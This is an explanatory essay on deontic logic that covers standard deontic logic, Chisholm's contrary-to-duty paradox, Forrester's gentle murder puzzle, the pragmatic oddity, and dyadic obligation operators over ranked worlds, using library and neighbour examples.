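# Conflicting obligations and contrary-to-duty reasoning in deontic logic

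## What is deontic logic, and what does its standard system say?

Deontic logic is the formal study of what follows from statements about obligation, permission and prohibition. The name comes from a Greek word for what is binding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic*, it entered English when the philosopher C. D. Broad suggested it to Georg Henrik von Wright, who founded the modern subject. Philosophers developed it first, with ethics and law in mind. Computer scientists took it up in the 1980s because they needed to describe how a system ought to behave without assuming that it always does.

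A library requires readers to return borrowed books by Friday, and anyone who returns a book late must pay a fine. The duty to return the book is a primary obligation, meaning a duty that holds before anything has gone wrong. A reader who still has the book after Friday has committed a violation, meaning that the duty was in force and the reader did not fulfil it. The duty to pay the fine is a contrary-to-duty (CTD) obligation, a conditional duty whose condition is the breach of a primary one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives another example, in which someone who breaks a promise to help a friend ought to apologise the next day. People sometimes neglect their duties, and what they do afterwards still matters, so a logic of duty that could not represent CTD obligations would leave out a large part of its subject.

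Duties can also conflict. Suppose the reader has promised a colleague that the book will be on the colleague's desk all weekend. The reader cannot both keep the promise and obey the library, so this is a normative conflict. Some conflicts are easy to settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives an example from the literature in which a parent has a lunch appointment but also has a choking child who needs a hospital, and the child clearly comes first. A conflict is a dilemma only when no duty overrides the others.

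Most real rules also have exceptions. If a storm closes the library on Friday, another rule may move the deadline to Monday. The Friday rule is then defeasible, meaning that its conclusion holds unless a competing rule blocks it. Returning the book on Monday would normally break the Friday rule and incur a fine, but after the storm it does neither.

The library is also a stock example in computing. *Introduction*, McNamara and Prakken's survey of the field, mentions a database with the constraint that books ought to be returned within three weeks. The designers have to allow data that violates this constraint, since otherwise the database could not accurately record an overdue book.

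### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Modern deontic logic is based on a comparison of obligation and permission with necessity and possibility. Scholars in the Islamic world had drawn this comparison by the tenth century and European scholars before the fourteenth, and Leibniz set it out explicitly. The Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally published the first symbolic system in 1926, but it failed because one could prove in it that something ought to be the case if and only if it is the case. Deontic logic became an active field only with von Wright's *Deontic Logic* (1951), which drew on the modal logic (the logic of necessity and possibility) developed since Mally wrote.

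The language has one basic operator. Let A stand for any sentence, such as "the reader returns the book by Friday". Then OA reads "it ought to be that A". The other notions follow by definition:

- A is forbidden when O(not A), that is, when its opposite ought to be.
- A is permitted when not O(not A), that is, when nothing requires its opposite.
- A is optional when neither OA nor O(not A) holds.

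One could equally well start from permission and define an act as obligatory when its opposite is not permitted. Von Wright called optional acts "indifferent" and gave the example of a smoking compartment on a train, where a passenger may smoke or refrain. Later writers have objected to the word because an optional act, such as attending a staff meeting, may still matter.

Under these definitions, everything is obligatory, forbidden or optional. It is a further claim that nothing is more than one of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that this claim amounts to the principle that A and not A are never both obligatory. The traditional scheme therefore ruled out conflicting duties long before anyone wrote that principle down as an axiom.

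The definition of permission is open to doubt for a separate reason. It makes A permitted whenever no norm forbids A, even if the rules don't address A at all. Before any legislature had considered whether a website could store its visitors' searches, it would have been natural to call the matter legally undecided, but the definitions don't allow for that category. Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues (2013), in *Deontic Logic*, regard this definition of permission as naive and point to finer notions now in use, including explicit permission and permission as an exception to an existing obligation.

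### The axioms of standard deontic logic

Obligation differs from necessity in that whatever is necessary is true, while something obligatory may be false, as when a borrower fails to return a book on time. Logicians therefore replaced the principle that necessity implies truth with a weaker one, that whatever is obligatory is permitted. The result is the modal logic KD, which became known as standard deontic logic (SDL). Broersen and colleagues call the name a misnomer because nobody treats the system as the standard any longer, though logicians still use it as the benchmark for describing every rival.

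SDL contains all of ordinary propositional logic, including the rule that B follows from A and "if A, then B". It writes "if A, then B" as A → B, a weak conditional that is false when A is true and B is false, and true otherwise. SDL adds three principles about O, and the two at the bottom of the table follow from them.

| Principle | Form | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| K schema | O(A → B) → (OA → OB) | If a conditional ought to hold and its condition ought to hold, then its consequence ought to hold. |
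| Axiom D | OA → not O(not A) | Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. |
| Rule for logical truths | If A is a theorem, so is OA | Whatever logic alone guarantees ought to be. |
| Aggregation (derived) | (OA and OB) → O(A and B) | Two duties make one joint duty. |
| Inheritance (derived) | If A → B is a theorem, so is OA → OB | Whatever follows logically from a duty is itself a duty. |

To prove inheritance, suppose that A → B is a theorem. By the rule for logical truths, O(A → B) is also a theorem, and the K schema turns this into OA → OB. Aggregation follows from inheritance and the K schema. The formula A → (B → (A and B)) is a truth of propositional logic, so by inheritance OA implies O(B → (A and B)). By the K schema, this implies OB → O(A and B), so OA and OB together imply O(A and B).

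These principles support everyday inferences that would be hard to do without when running a library or writing a contract. If a reader ought to go to the library, and it ought to be that if they go, they take the book along, then by the K schema they ought to take the book. If a reader ought to return a novel and ought to return an atlas, then by aggregation they ought to return both.

But each principle has critics. The rule for logical truths implies that there are always some obligations, although there was presumably a time before rational agents existed when nobody had a duty to do anything. Few logicians defend the rule on its merits. They keep it because it places SDL in a family of modal logics whose mathematics they already understand, and because the trivial obligations it creates, such as the obligation that it rain or not rain, do little harm.

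Inheritance is more contentious. "The reader returns the book" entails "the reader returns the book or burns it", so in SDL a duty to return the book implies a duty to return it or burn it. A reader who burns the book then fulfils the second duty. The Danish philosopher Alf Ross published the original version of this puzzle in 1941, using a duty to post a letter. Defenders of inheritance reply that the weaker statement is true but misleading, because someone who knew that the book had to be returned would simply say so. That seems a fair answer to Ross's example, but it does not settle whether inheritance is safe when a duty presupposes that something bad has already happened.

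Axiom D rules out conflicting obligations. If the reader's promise to the colleague requires keeping the book past Friday, and the duty to the library requires returning it by then, it is a contradiction to say that both are obligations. Deleting the axiom does not solve the problem by itself, because aggregation and inheritance then imply that a single conflict makes everything obligatory, a result known as deontic explosion.

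McNamara and Prakken note that the operators in von Wright's 1951 system, unlike those in SDL, applied to actions. One could write that returning a book is obligatory but could not put one obligation inside another. Von Wright also rejected the rule that logical truths are obligatory. McNamara (2010), in *Supplement to Deontic Logic*, writes that Arthur Prior, Alan Ross Anderson, Stig Kanger and Jaakko Hintikka soon moved to operators on whole sentences, and that von Wright followed them in the 1960s.

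### Ideal worlds

The axioms give rules for proof. To explain what OA means, logicians turned to possible worlds, an approach that spread in the late 1950s and early 1960s. A possible world is a complete way things might be, in which every sentence is either true or false. Each world w has a set of ideal alternatives, the worlds in which everything goes as the norms of w require. OA is true at w when A is true in all of these alternatives, and A is permitted at w when A is true in at least one.

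Every world must have at least one ideal alternative. Logicians call this condition seriality, and it corresponds to axiom D. If OA is true at w, then A is true in every ideal alternative of w, including at least one world v. If O(not A) were also true at w, both A and not A would be true at v, which is impossible. Without seriality, a world could have no ideal alternatives, and every sentence would be obligatory there because there would be no ideal alternative in which it was false.

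A model with three worlds illustrates the definitions. Let r be "the book is back by Friday" and f be "the reader pays a fine".

| World | Is the book back by Friday? | Does the reader pay a fine? | Ideal alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | yes | no | w1 |
| w2 | no | yes | w1 |
| w3 | no | no | w1 |

Or is true at all three worlds because r is true at w1, the only ideal alternative of every world. At w2 and w3 the book is late, so r is false there even though Or is true. SDL represents a violation this way, without contradiction. Since f is false at w1, O(not f) is also true everywhere, which means that in this model the reader ought not to pay a fine. Nothing is optional, because every sentence is either true at the only ideal world, and so obligatory, or false there, and so forbidden. If we add a fourth world in which the reader returns the book on time and borrows another, and count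 it as ideal alongside w1, then borrowing another book becomes optional because it happens in one ideal world but not the other.

In this model, w1 is ideal by its own standards, but SDL does not require this of every ideal world. A world can be ideal relative to ours and still have unmet obligations of its own. To rule this out, we must add the axiom O(OA → A), roughly "it ought to be that obligations are fulfilled". In the semantics, this axiom corresponds to the condition that every ideal alternative is among its own ideal alternatives.

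### What the ideal worlds leave out

A late reader who pays the fine (w2) has done better than one who does not (w3). The library's rule about fines exists to mark that difference, but the model does not represent it. At w3, where the book is overdue and the fine unpaid, O(not f) is still true, because in the only ideal world the reader owes no fine and so pays none.

Writing the rule as O(not r → f), "it ought to be that if the book is late, the reader pays", gives a late reader no guidance, because the apparent opposite, O(not r → not f), "it ought to be that if the book is late, the reader does not pay", is also true in the model. Both formulas are true only because the book is on time at w1 and a conditional with a false condition counts as true.

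Choosing different ideal alternatives does not help. Suppose w2 is the only ideal alternative of w3. Then Of is true at w3, as we wanted, so the late reader ought to pay. But O(not r) is also true there, so the reader ought to return the book late, and the lateness that led to the fine is no longer a violation. To keep both Or and Of at w3, we would need ideal worlds in which the reader returns the book on time and still pays the fine, but a sensible library does not want punctual readers to pay fines.

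Changing the model does not remove the difficulty. SDL has an alternative semantics in which worlds are ranked from better to worse, and OA is true when A is true in all the best worlds. This ranking can place w2 above w3. The valid formulas are still those of SDL, because the truth of OA depends only on the best worlds and no formula in the language can express how the other worlds are ranked.

Kanger and Anderson independently found another way to derive much the same system. Kanger introduced a constant, d, for "all normative demands are met", assumed that d is possible, and defined OA as "necessarily, if d, then A". Every theorem of SDL follows. The constant makes violation explicit, since not d means that some demand is unmet. But it does not distinguish one unmet demand from several, or a late book with the fine paid from one with the fine unpaid.

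SDL thus divides worlds only into ideal and non-ideal. It cannot rank the non-ideal worlds, but a CTD obligation requires someone to bring about the better of them when the ideal ones are no longer attainable. In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm turned this limitation into a puzzle, using four ordinary sentences about a man who ought to help his neighbours but does not.

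## Why can the standard system not describe duties that arise from a breach?

Chisholm's article on contrary-to-duty imperatives took up four pages of the journal *Analysis* in December 1963. It contains four sentences that logicians now call Chisholm's set:

- **C1.** A man ought to go to his neighbours' aid.
- **C2.** It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
- **C3.** If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
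- **C4.** He does not go.

C1 is a primary obligation, C4 describes its breach, and C3 is the CTD obligation that the breach brings into force. The sentences seem consistent, since people do fail their neighbours and it is still wrong to raise false hopes when they do. They also seem independent, in that none follows from the others. For example, someone could accept C1 but reject C3 because they think a reassuring lie would do no harm if the man stays at home. A good translation into SDL should preserve both consistency and independence, but no translation does.

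As Ostalé García (2014) explains in *Sellars y los imperativos contrarios al deber*, Chisholm wanted to show that the deontic logics of the time had no adequate way to write a CTD obligation, not to build a paradox. Prior had already found that once A is obligatory, O(not A → B) is true whatever B is, which is the flaw that appeared in the library model. He suggested moving the operator inside the conditional, to not A → OB, and Chisholm used his four sentences to argue that this fails too.

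Any difficulty in translating C3 applies to conditional obligations in general because, as Ostalé García points out, a conditional obligation is contrary-to-duty only relative to other norms. "If you light a fire, stay with it" is a CTD obligation in a forest where fires are forbidden and an ordinary rule on a beach where they are not.

### The contradiction and the two kinds of detachment

Let g be "he goes to his neighbours' aid" and t be "he tells them he is coming". In the most literal translation, O appears where "ought" appears in the English.

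| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Og | C1 |
| 2 | O(g → t) | C2 |
| 3 | not g → O(not t) | C3 |
| 4 | not g | C4 |
| 5 | O(g → t) → (Og → Ot) | K schema |
| 6 | Og → Ot | lines 2 and 5 |
| 7 | Ot | lines 1 and 6 |
| 8 | O(not t) | lines 3 and 4 |
| 9 | Ot → not O(not t) | axiom D |
| 10 | not O(not t) | lines 7 and 9 |

Line 10 contradicts line 8.

Line 7 uses deontic detachment, which infers that B ought to be from "if A, then B ought to be" and the obligation of A. Line 8 uses factual detachment, which infers the same conclusion from the same conditional and the fact A. Loewer and Belzer (1983), in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, credit the term "detachment" to the philosopher Patricia Greenspan. Both inferences are common in everyday reasoning. If a traveller ought to take the train, and ought to buy a ticket if they take it, it seems to follow that they ought to buy a ticket.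 If a driver has hit a parked car, and anyone who does that ought to leave a note, it seems to follow that the driver ought to leave a note.

SDL has two obvious ways to write a conditional obligation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* notes that each supports only one kind of detachment:

- O(A → B) supports deontic detachment, by the K schema. It does not support factual detachment, because A may be true in the actual world and false in every ideal one. O(A → B) is then true whatever B is, so it cannot establish OB.
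- A → OB supports factual detachment, by propositional logic. It does not support deontic detachment, because A may be obligatory but false. A → OB is then true even if OB is false.

The literal translation of C2 is O(A → B) and that of C3 is A → OB, so the proof uses both kinds of detachment.

Neither formula implies the other in SDL, but how people apply such rules does not show which formula is right. Ostalé García imagines a police officer enforcing the rule that Juan must carry a passport if he flies. Under either formula, the officer would watch Juan, ask for his passport if he boarded a plane, and order him off if he had none.

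According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers tended to divide over which kind of detachment to keep. Those who kept factual detachment held that C2 applies only in ideal circumstances, so it cannot guide the man once he is not going. Those who kept deontic detachment replied that he cannot escape one duty by breaking another. If he must go, and must tell his neighbours if he goes, then he must tell them, and staying at home cancels neither duty. But on this view a man who stays at home can never draw a conclusion from C3, so they had to explain its purpose.

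### Moving the operator or deleting axiom D

The other way to avoid the contradiction is to translate C2 or C3 less literally. O can go in two places in each conditional, so the pair has four possible translations.

| C2 | C3 | What goes wrong | What follows about telling |
|---|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | not g → O(not t) | The set is inconsistent. | Both Ot and O(not t) |
| g → Ot | not g → O(not t) | C2 follows from C4. | O(not t) |
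| O(g → t) | O(not g → not t) | C3 follows from C1. | Ot |
| g → Ot | O(not g → not t) | C2 follows from C4, and C3 from C1. | Neither |

If we write C2 as g → Ot, it is redundant because C4 makes g false, and a conditional with a false condition counts as true. For the same reason, g → O(not t) is true. If we write C3 as O(not g → not t), it is redundant because g logically implies not g → not t, so Og implies O(not g → not t) by inheritance. Og also implies O(not g → t). In English, the fact that the man stayed at home implies nothing about whether he should have announced a visit, and the fact that he ought to go implies nothing about what he should do if he doesn't.

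The last column shows that redundancy can affect which duties follow. On the third translation, the man who stays at home ought to tell his neighbours that he is coming, and nothing requires him not to. On the fourth, it doesn't follow that he ought to tell them or that he ought not to. Only the second gives the answer that C3 and C4 seem to require, which is that he ought not to tell them.

C2 is redundant because → is weak, so some logicians have blamed the conditional instead of the obligation operator. *On Chisholm's paradox* (1973) discusses the claim that SDL can express the four sentences if it has a stronger conditional, one that is not automatically true when its condition is false. This removes the redundancy, but McNamara and Prakken observe that such a logic stays consistent only by giving up one of the two kinds of detachment, usually the deontic kind.

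Another option is to keep the literal translation and delete axiom D, on which line 9 depends. Some philosophers favour deleting it for a separate reason, which is that they believe in genuine moral dilemmas. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this does not solve the puzzle, because lines 7 and 8 still imply that the man both ought and ought not to tell his neighbours, and the story contains no such dilemma. Someone who has made two incompatible promises has a reason to keep each, but a man who is staying at home has no apparent reason to tell his neighbours he is coming.

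The conflict between lines 7 and 8 also causes deontic explosion. By aggregation, the two lines give O(t and not t). A contradiction implies every sentence, so by inheritance everything is obligatory, including burning down the neighbours' house. Weakening aggregation or inheritance would stop the explosion but leave the spurious dilemma. When McNamara and Prakken surveyed the field, they knew of nobody who had proposed solving Chisholm's puzzle by accepting conflicting obligations.

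### Gentle murder

In 1984 James Forrester published a shorter puzzle. Smith ought not to murder Jones. If Smith does murder Jones, he ought to murder him gently. Smith murders Jones. Let m be "Smith murders Jones" and n be "Smith murders Jones gently".

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O(not m) | Smith ought not to murder Jones. |
| 2 | m → On | If he does, he ought to do it gently. |
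| 3 | m | He does. |
| 4 | On | lines 2 and 3, factual detachment |
| 5 | n → m | A gentle murder is a murder. |
| 6 | On → Om | line 5, inheritance |
| 7 | Om | lines 4 and 6 |
| 8 | not O(not m) | line 7, axiom D |

Line 8 contradicts line 1. The argument depends on SDL, the fact that Smith commits the murder, and line 5, which drops the adverb "gently". Robinson calls this kind of step a principle for adverbial detachment in *Reply to "Forrester's Paradox"* (1986).

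Forrester's argument depends on inheritance, unlike Chisholm's. In Chisholm's set, premise C2 links going to telling, and the K schema lets us derive a duty to tell from the duty to go. In Forrester's, gentle murder entails murder by its meaning, and we need inheritance to derive a duty to murder from the duty to murder gently. A logic could therefore keep the K schema but give up inheritance and the rule for logical truths, which would avoid Forrester's contradiction but not Chisholm's. Deleting axiom D helps even less than it did before, because line 7, a duty to murder Jones, is unacceptable on its own.

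Prakken and Sergot argue in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations* that a logic needs inheritance in at least a restricted form, although giving it up has some appeal because Ross's puzzle about posting or burning a letter already counted against it. Someone who ought not to kill must surely be able to infer that they ought not to kill by strangling, and inheritance allows this step because not killing implies not killing by strangling.

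The restriction is hard to place. The same reasoning leads from O(not m) to O(not n), a duty not to murder Jones gently, which directly contradicts line 4. Strangling and gentle murder have the same logical relation to killing, so a rule that permits one inference and blocks the other must depend on something besides logical form. The obvious difference is that Smith has a CTD obligation about gentleness and none about strangling, but SDL cannot take that into account.

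A different reply is that line 2 gets the scope of "ought" wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong (1985) published *A Solution to Forrester's Paradox of Gentle Murder* the year after Forrester's article, and McNamara and Prakken describe a scope-based diagnosis inspired by Héctor-Neri Castañeda. On this view, only the gentleness falls within the scope of O. The murder is part of the circumstances, and Smith's duty is to make it gentle, so no duty to commit murder follows.

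This reading of the English is natural but difficult to express in SDL. O applies to a whole sentence that is true or false in each ideal world, and in those worlds Smith does not murder Jones. If the sentence is "there is a murder and it is gentle", it implies m and the contradiction returns. If it is "any murder is gentle", it is true in the ideal worlds only because they contain no murder, and "any murder is brutal" is true there for the same reason.

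A defender could reply that the sentence is about Smith's particular act, which might have been gentle without being a murder. This scope reply is harder to make for Prakken and Sergot's variant, in which the rules for a holiday cottage forbid a fence but require any fence to be white. It is unclear how this fence could be white in a world where the cottage has no fence. Even if the reply works for Forrester's example, it doesn't help with Chisholm's set, because telling the neighbours is not a way of going to them.

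Forrester's example also counts against unrestricted factual detachment. Suppose that Smith is going to murder Jones but could still refrain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is implausible that Smith should be obliged to do something only slightly less terrible merely because he will do something terrible. In Chisholm's case, supporters of factual detachment could say that C2 concerns only ideal circumstances. It is much harder to say that Smith's duty not to murder Jones gently is merely ideal, because he can still refrain from murdering him.

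### The pragmatic oddity

Prakken and Sergot identified a further problem, the pragmatic oddity, which does not involve a contradiction. You ought to keep your promise. If you do not keep it, you ought to apologise. You do not keep it. Let k be "you keep your promise" and a be "you apologise". These three sentences translate as Ok, not k → Oa, and not k. Factual detachment gives Oa, and aggregation then gives O(k and a), a duty to keep the promise and also apologise for breaking it.

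Each duty is reasonable on its own, since you did wrong by breaking the promise and should now apologise. The joint duty to keep the promise and apologise seems wrong, because nobody who keeps a promise has anything to apologise for. In SDL's semantics, you do both in every ideal world, just as punctual readers would have had to pay fines in the library example.

SDL treats k and a as unrelated sentences, so O(k and a) is merely odd. But if a means "you apologise for a breach that has happened", then a implies not k. Oa then gives O(not k) by inheritance, which contradicts Ok by axiom D. This is a version of Forrester's puzzle. The effect is milder in Chisholm's set, where lines 1 and 8 combine into O(g and not t), a duty to turn up unannounced, which a person could sensibly fulfil.

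The oddity affects several proposals that avoid outright contradiction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies it in SDL without axiom D, in the translation that writes C2 as g → Ot, and in several logics with stronger conditionals. In all of these, the breach produces a second duty that combines with the first.

One response is to restrict aggregation. In *A Computational Model for Pragmatic Oddity*, Governatori and Rotolo allow a joint obligation only when none of its duties depends on the violation of another. The duty to apologise depends on the broken promise, so it does not combine with the duty to keep the promise, while the duties to return a novel and to return an atlas still combine. SDL cannot adopt this restriction without a new semantics, because if k and a are each true in every ideal world, then so is "k and a".

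### Tests for a solution

Loewer and Belzer set out four conditions that people had placed on a translation of Chisholm's set: consistency, independence, and the validity of each kind of detachment. SDL cannot meet all four. They asked instead that a solution account for whatever plausibility each kind of detachment has. In 2002 José Carmo and Andrew Jones published a longer list, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as nine requirements. The table applies these requirements to Chisholm's set and shows how SDL fares.

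| Requirement | What it asks for | How SDL fares |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Consistency | C1 to C4 do not lead to a contradiction. | The literal translation fails. |
| 2. Independence | None of the four follows from the others. | The other three translations fail. |
| 3. Generality | The solution also covers examples without actions or times. | SDL's formulas apply to such examples, but the same failures recur. |
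| 4. Like form | C2 and C3 have the same logical structure. | The literal translation fails, as does the one that reverses its placements of O. |
| 5. Actual duties | It follows that the man, who is not going, ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming. | Writing C3 as O(not g → not t) fails. |
| 6. Ideal duties | It follows that ideally he ought to go and tell them. | Writing C2 as g → Ot fails. |
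| 7. Violation | The logic can express that someone has violated an obligation. | SDL passes, since Og and not g can be true together. |
| 8. No pragmatic oddity | The primary and CTD duties do not merge into a joint duty. | Writing C3 as not g → O(not t) fails. |
| 9. Separate translation | The form of each sentence does not depend on the others in the set. | Changing the form of C2 only to avoid the contradiction fails. |

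The third requirement exists because many proposed solutions rely on differences between actions or between times. Prakken and Sergot devised an example that has neither. There ought to be no dogs in a neighbourhood. If there are no dogs, there ought to be no warning signs. If there are dogs, there ought to be warning signs. There are dogs. These sentences have the same structure as Chisholm's, but they concern only states of affairs, and the dogs and the signs can be present at the same time.

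The requirements of consistency and independence are hard to dispute, because the English sentences plainly have both properties. The requirement of like form is more debatable, since Chisholm's wording puts "ought" outside the conditional in C2 and inside it in C3. The list is also not a neutral test, because Carmo and Jones were defending their own logic, which has separate operators for ideal and actual obligations. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that logic meets all nine requirements. However, *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones for contrary-to-duty obligations* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2020) later showed that one condition on the logic's models conflicts with the others, and proposed a repair.

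The fifth and sixth requirements are the hardest to satisfy together. Deriving the ideal duty to tell the neighbours requires deontic detachment, and deriving the actual duty not to tell them requires factual detachment. If both conclusions use the same O, axiom D makes them contradictory. A logic that meets both requirements and keeps axiom D must therefore distinguish the two duties, for example by the kind of obligation, the time at which it holds or the circumstances taken as given.

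## Does a conditional obligation operator solve Chisholm's puzzle?

SDL can express a conditional obligation only by combining O and →, and all four ways of doing this for Chisholm's set fail. In the late 1960s, the Swedish philosophers Sven Danielsson and Bengt Hansson treated conditional obligation as basic, using a single two-place (dyadic) operator. In current notation, O(B|A) reads "given A, it ought to be that B".

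Hansson's 1969 semantics ranks all possible worlds from better to worse. O(B|A) is true when B is true in all the best worlds among those where A is true. An unconditional duty OB is the special case where the condition A is a logical truth, so OB is true when B is true in all the best worlds overall.

The dyadic operator, unlike the formulas of SDL, can describe how worlds below the best ones are ranked. In the library example, O(f|not r) is true when the reader pays the fine in all the best worlds where the book is late, so it expresses the difference between w2 and w3.

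### Chisholm's set on four worlds

As before, let g be "he goes to his neighbours' aid" and t be "he tells them he is coming". Suppose the four possible outcomes have this ranking, with 0 the best:

| Rank | What the man does | g | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | He goes and tells them. | true | true |
| 1 | He goes without telling them. | true | false |
| 2 | He stays at home and says nothing. | false | false |
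| 3 | He tells them he is coming and stays at home. | false | true |

Each of the four sentences now has a straightforward translation:

- **C1** is Og. The best world overall has rank 0, and he goes there, so C1 is true.
- **C2** is O(t|g). He goes in the worlds ranked 0 and 1. The better of these is 0, where he tells them, so C2 is true.
- **C3** is O(not t|not g). He stays at home in the worlds ranked 2 and 3. The better of these is 2, where he says nothing, so C3 is true.
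- **C4** is not g, which is true in the worlds ranked 2 and 3.

All four sentences are true in the worlds ranked 2 and 3, so the set is consistent. Xavier Parent uses a similar model to introduce his survey of these logics in the *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems Volume 2* (Gabbay, Horty and colleagues, 2021).

The sentences are also independent, since each can be false while the other three are true. Swapping ranks 0 and 1 makes only C2 false, and swapping ranks 2 and 3 makes only C3 false. Moving both stay-at-home worlds above the other two makes only C1 false. In the original ranking, C4 is false at rank 0 while C1 to C3 are true. C2 and C3 also have the same logical form, which is impossible in any SDL translation that keeps the four sentences consistent and independent.

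A conditional obligation operator handles Forrester's gentle murder puzzle in the same way. The best worlds contain no murder, and the best of the worlds with a murder are those where it is gentle. So O(not m) and O(n|m) are both true, and they do not imply a duty to murder Jones.

### Principles for ranked worlds

Lennart Åqvist developed Hansson's idea into three axiom systems of increasing strength, E, F and G. *Dyadic obligations* (2024) describes E as the weakest known logic of this kind, since it requires nothing at all of the ranking. Its principles include:

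- **Identity:** O(A|A).
- **The K schema under a condition:** O(B → C|A) → (O(B|A) → O(C|A)).
- **Widening the condition:** O(C|A and B) → O(B → C|A).

F adds a conditional version of axiom D, under which O(B|A) and O(not B|A) are never both true if A is possible. G adds rational monotony, the principle that if C is obligatory given A, and B is permitted given A, then C is obligatory given A and B. Doing something permitted therefore leaves your other duties in place.

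Parent introduced F+(CM), a system between F and G, with the more cautious principle that if B and C are both obligatory given A, then C is obligatory given A and B. Fulfilling one duty therefore leaves the others in place. None of these systems lets us add arbitrary conditions to a duty. If they did, the duty to tell the neighbours would hold even given that the man stays at home, which contradicts C3.

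Parent's main contribution is a set of completeness theorems. Completeness and soundness together mean that a system proves exactly the formulas that are true in every model of some class. The theorems therefore show which assumptions about the ranking each principle needs. For example, F corresponds to rankings in which every possible condition has at least one best world.

The results also depend on what "best" means. On a strict reading, a best world is at least as good as every alternative, while a lenient reading requires only that no alternative be better. If the only two worlds are incomparable, both are best on the lenient reading and neither is on the strict one.

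The choice of reading affects which theorems follow from transitivity, the assumption that if one world is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. Some moral philosophers and economists doubt this assumption. Parent's survey shows that on the lenient reading, adding transitivity to the models for E, F or F+(CM) yields no new theorems, so doubters can drop it from those models without losing any. Reaching G on that reading requires both transitivity and the assumption that any two worlds are comparable. On the strict reading, adding transitivity to the models for F+(CM) is enough to reach G.

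An algorithm can decide whether a formula is a theorem of any of the four systems. For F+(CM) and G, *LEGO-like Small-Model Constructions for Åqvist's Logics* (2024) shows that this problem is co-NP-complete, as is checking whether a formula is valid in ordinary propositional logic.

### What the man ought to do now

In the world ranked 2, the man is at home and has said nothing. C3 and C4 are true there, but O(not t) is false, because he tells his neighbours in the best world overall. Factual detachment therefore fails. Deontic detachment holds, because if the best worlds are all g-worlds and the best g-worlds are all t-worlds, then the best worlds are all t-worlds. C1 and C2 therefore imply that the man ought to tell his neighbours he is coming, even though he is not coming. Won (2021), in *Chisholm's Paradox Revisited*, calls this result "deeply unsatisfactory".

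We cannot repair this by adding factual detachment to Åqvist's systems. Identity gives O(A|A) for every A, so with factual detachment any true A would imply OA, and whatever happens would be what ought to happen. Mally's system of 1926 failed for much the same reason. Some logicians reject identity even without factual detachment, because it implies that Smith ought to murder Jones given that he does. Hansson, and later Prakken and Sergot, defended it. Identity is easier to accept if we read the condition as what we are taking for granted, not as something that generates a duty.

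The semantics has a related problem. Factual detachment becomes valid if the actual world is always one of the best worlds among those that satisfy a condition true in it. But then the actual world is one of the best overall, so OA implies A and nobody can violate a duty.

Even so, there is a good case for factual detachment. People make CTD rules so that someone who has broken a duty can find out what to do next. Someone who has broken a promise and accepts that promise-breakers ought to apologise would be puzzled to hear that nothing follows about whether they ought to apologise. The dyadic operator yields "given that you broke it, you ought to apologise", but it provides no rule for when you can drop the "given".

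Judith DeCew objected that a true condition is not enough to detach an obligation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued that while I can still keep my promise, I ought to keep it, even if it is true that I won't. On her view, we may detach the duty to apologise only once the breach is settled, meaning nothing can now prevent it. Greenspan argued similarly.

Deontic detachment is most plausible before anything has gone wrong. A man who ought to visit his neighbours tomorrow, and ought to announce the visit if he makes it, has good reason to phone them tonight. Without deontic detachment, he could not derive a duty to phone from these two duties. The rule seems wrong only when he can no longer go and the phone call would mislead them.

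Other logicians kept factual detachment by replacing → with a stronger conditional, the counterfactual "if A were the case, B would be". If we write C2 as "if he were to go, he ought to tell them", the set is consistent and C2 no longer follows from C4. But Chisholm's C2 begins "it ought to be that", and the philosopher James Tomberlin argued that O should govern the whole conditional. On that reading, in every ideal world the man goes and would tell his neighbours if he went, so he tells them. Ot follows, and C3 and C4 still give O(not t), so the contradiction returns. A defender can insist on the first translation, but avoiding the contradiction is a poor reason for choosing it.

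Égré, Rossi and Sprenger (2025) also keep a one-place O and change the conditional. They give it three truth values and let the condition restrict the scope of an "ought" in the consequent. The condition then has much the same role as A in O(B|A), without a new operator.

### The contrary-to-duty trilemma

Won argues that the choice between the two kinds of detachment is not the real difficulty. Part of the trouble is that Chisholm's story fits three different situations:

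- **He can still go.** The man is out of town and doesn't go, but a train tonight would get him there. He ought to go, and he ought to tell his neighbours that he is coming.
- **His duty has lapsed.** Bad weather has stopped all the trains. It is no longer the case that he ought to go, and he ought not to say that he is coming.
- **He has violated his duty.** He is, say, a firefighter whose job is to help, and he has missed the last train. The duty to go still applies to him, and he ought not to say that he is coming.

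Hansson's semantics can deal with the first two cases by changing which worlds are available. While the train is running, the best available world is the one ranked 0. When the weather stops the trains, only the worlds ranked 2 and 3 remain, and the one ranked 2 is better. He goes in neither, so Og is false. That is correct for someone stopped by the weather but wrong for the firefighter, who has a duty and is failing in it. Prakken and Sergot's example of the dogs and the warning signs supports the third reading, because the ban on dogs clearly remains in force while a dog is there.

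An account of the firefighter's case must meet three requirements. It must represent the violation by making Og and not g both true. It must yield the new duty, O(not t). And it must not create tension between these duties, since the man does not face a dilemma. Accounts based on the best worlds face a trilemma because they can meet any two of these requirements but not all three.

| Version of the semantics | Represents the violation | Yields the new duty | Avoids tension |
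|---|---|---|---|
| The actual world need not be among the best | Yes | No | Yes |
| The actual world is always among the best | No | Yes | Yes |
| Factual detachment holds and deontic detachment does not | Yes | Yes | No |

The last row is the most informative. In a system with exactly the detachment rule that the firefighter's case seems to need, Og and O(not t) would both be true, so in the best worlds he would go without telling anyone. This is the pragmatic oddity again, and choosing the other kind of detachment would not have prevented it. It arises because both duties are evaluated over the same set of worlds.

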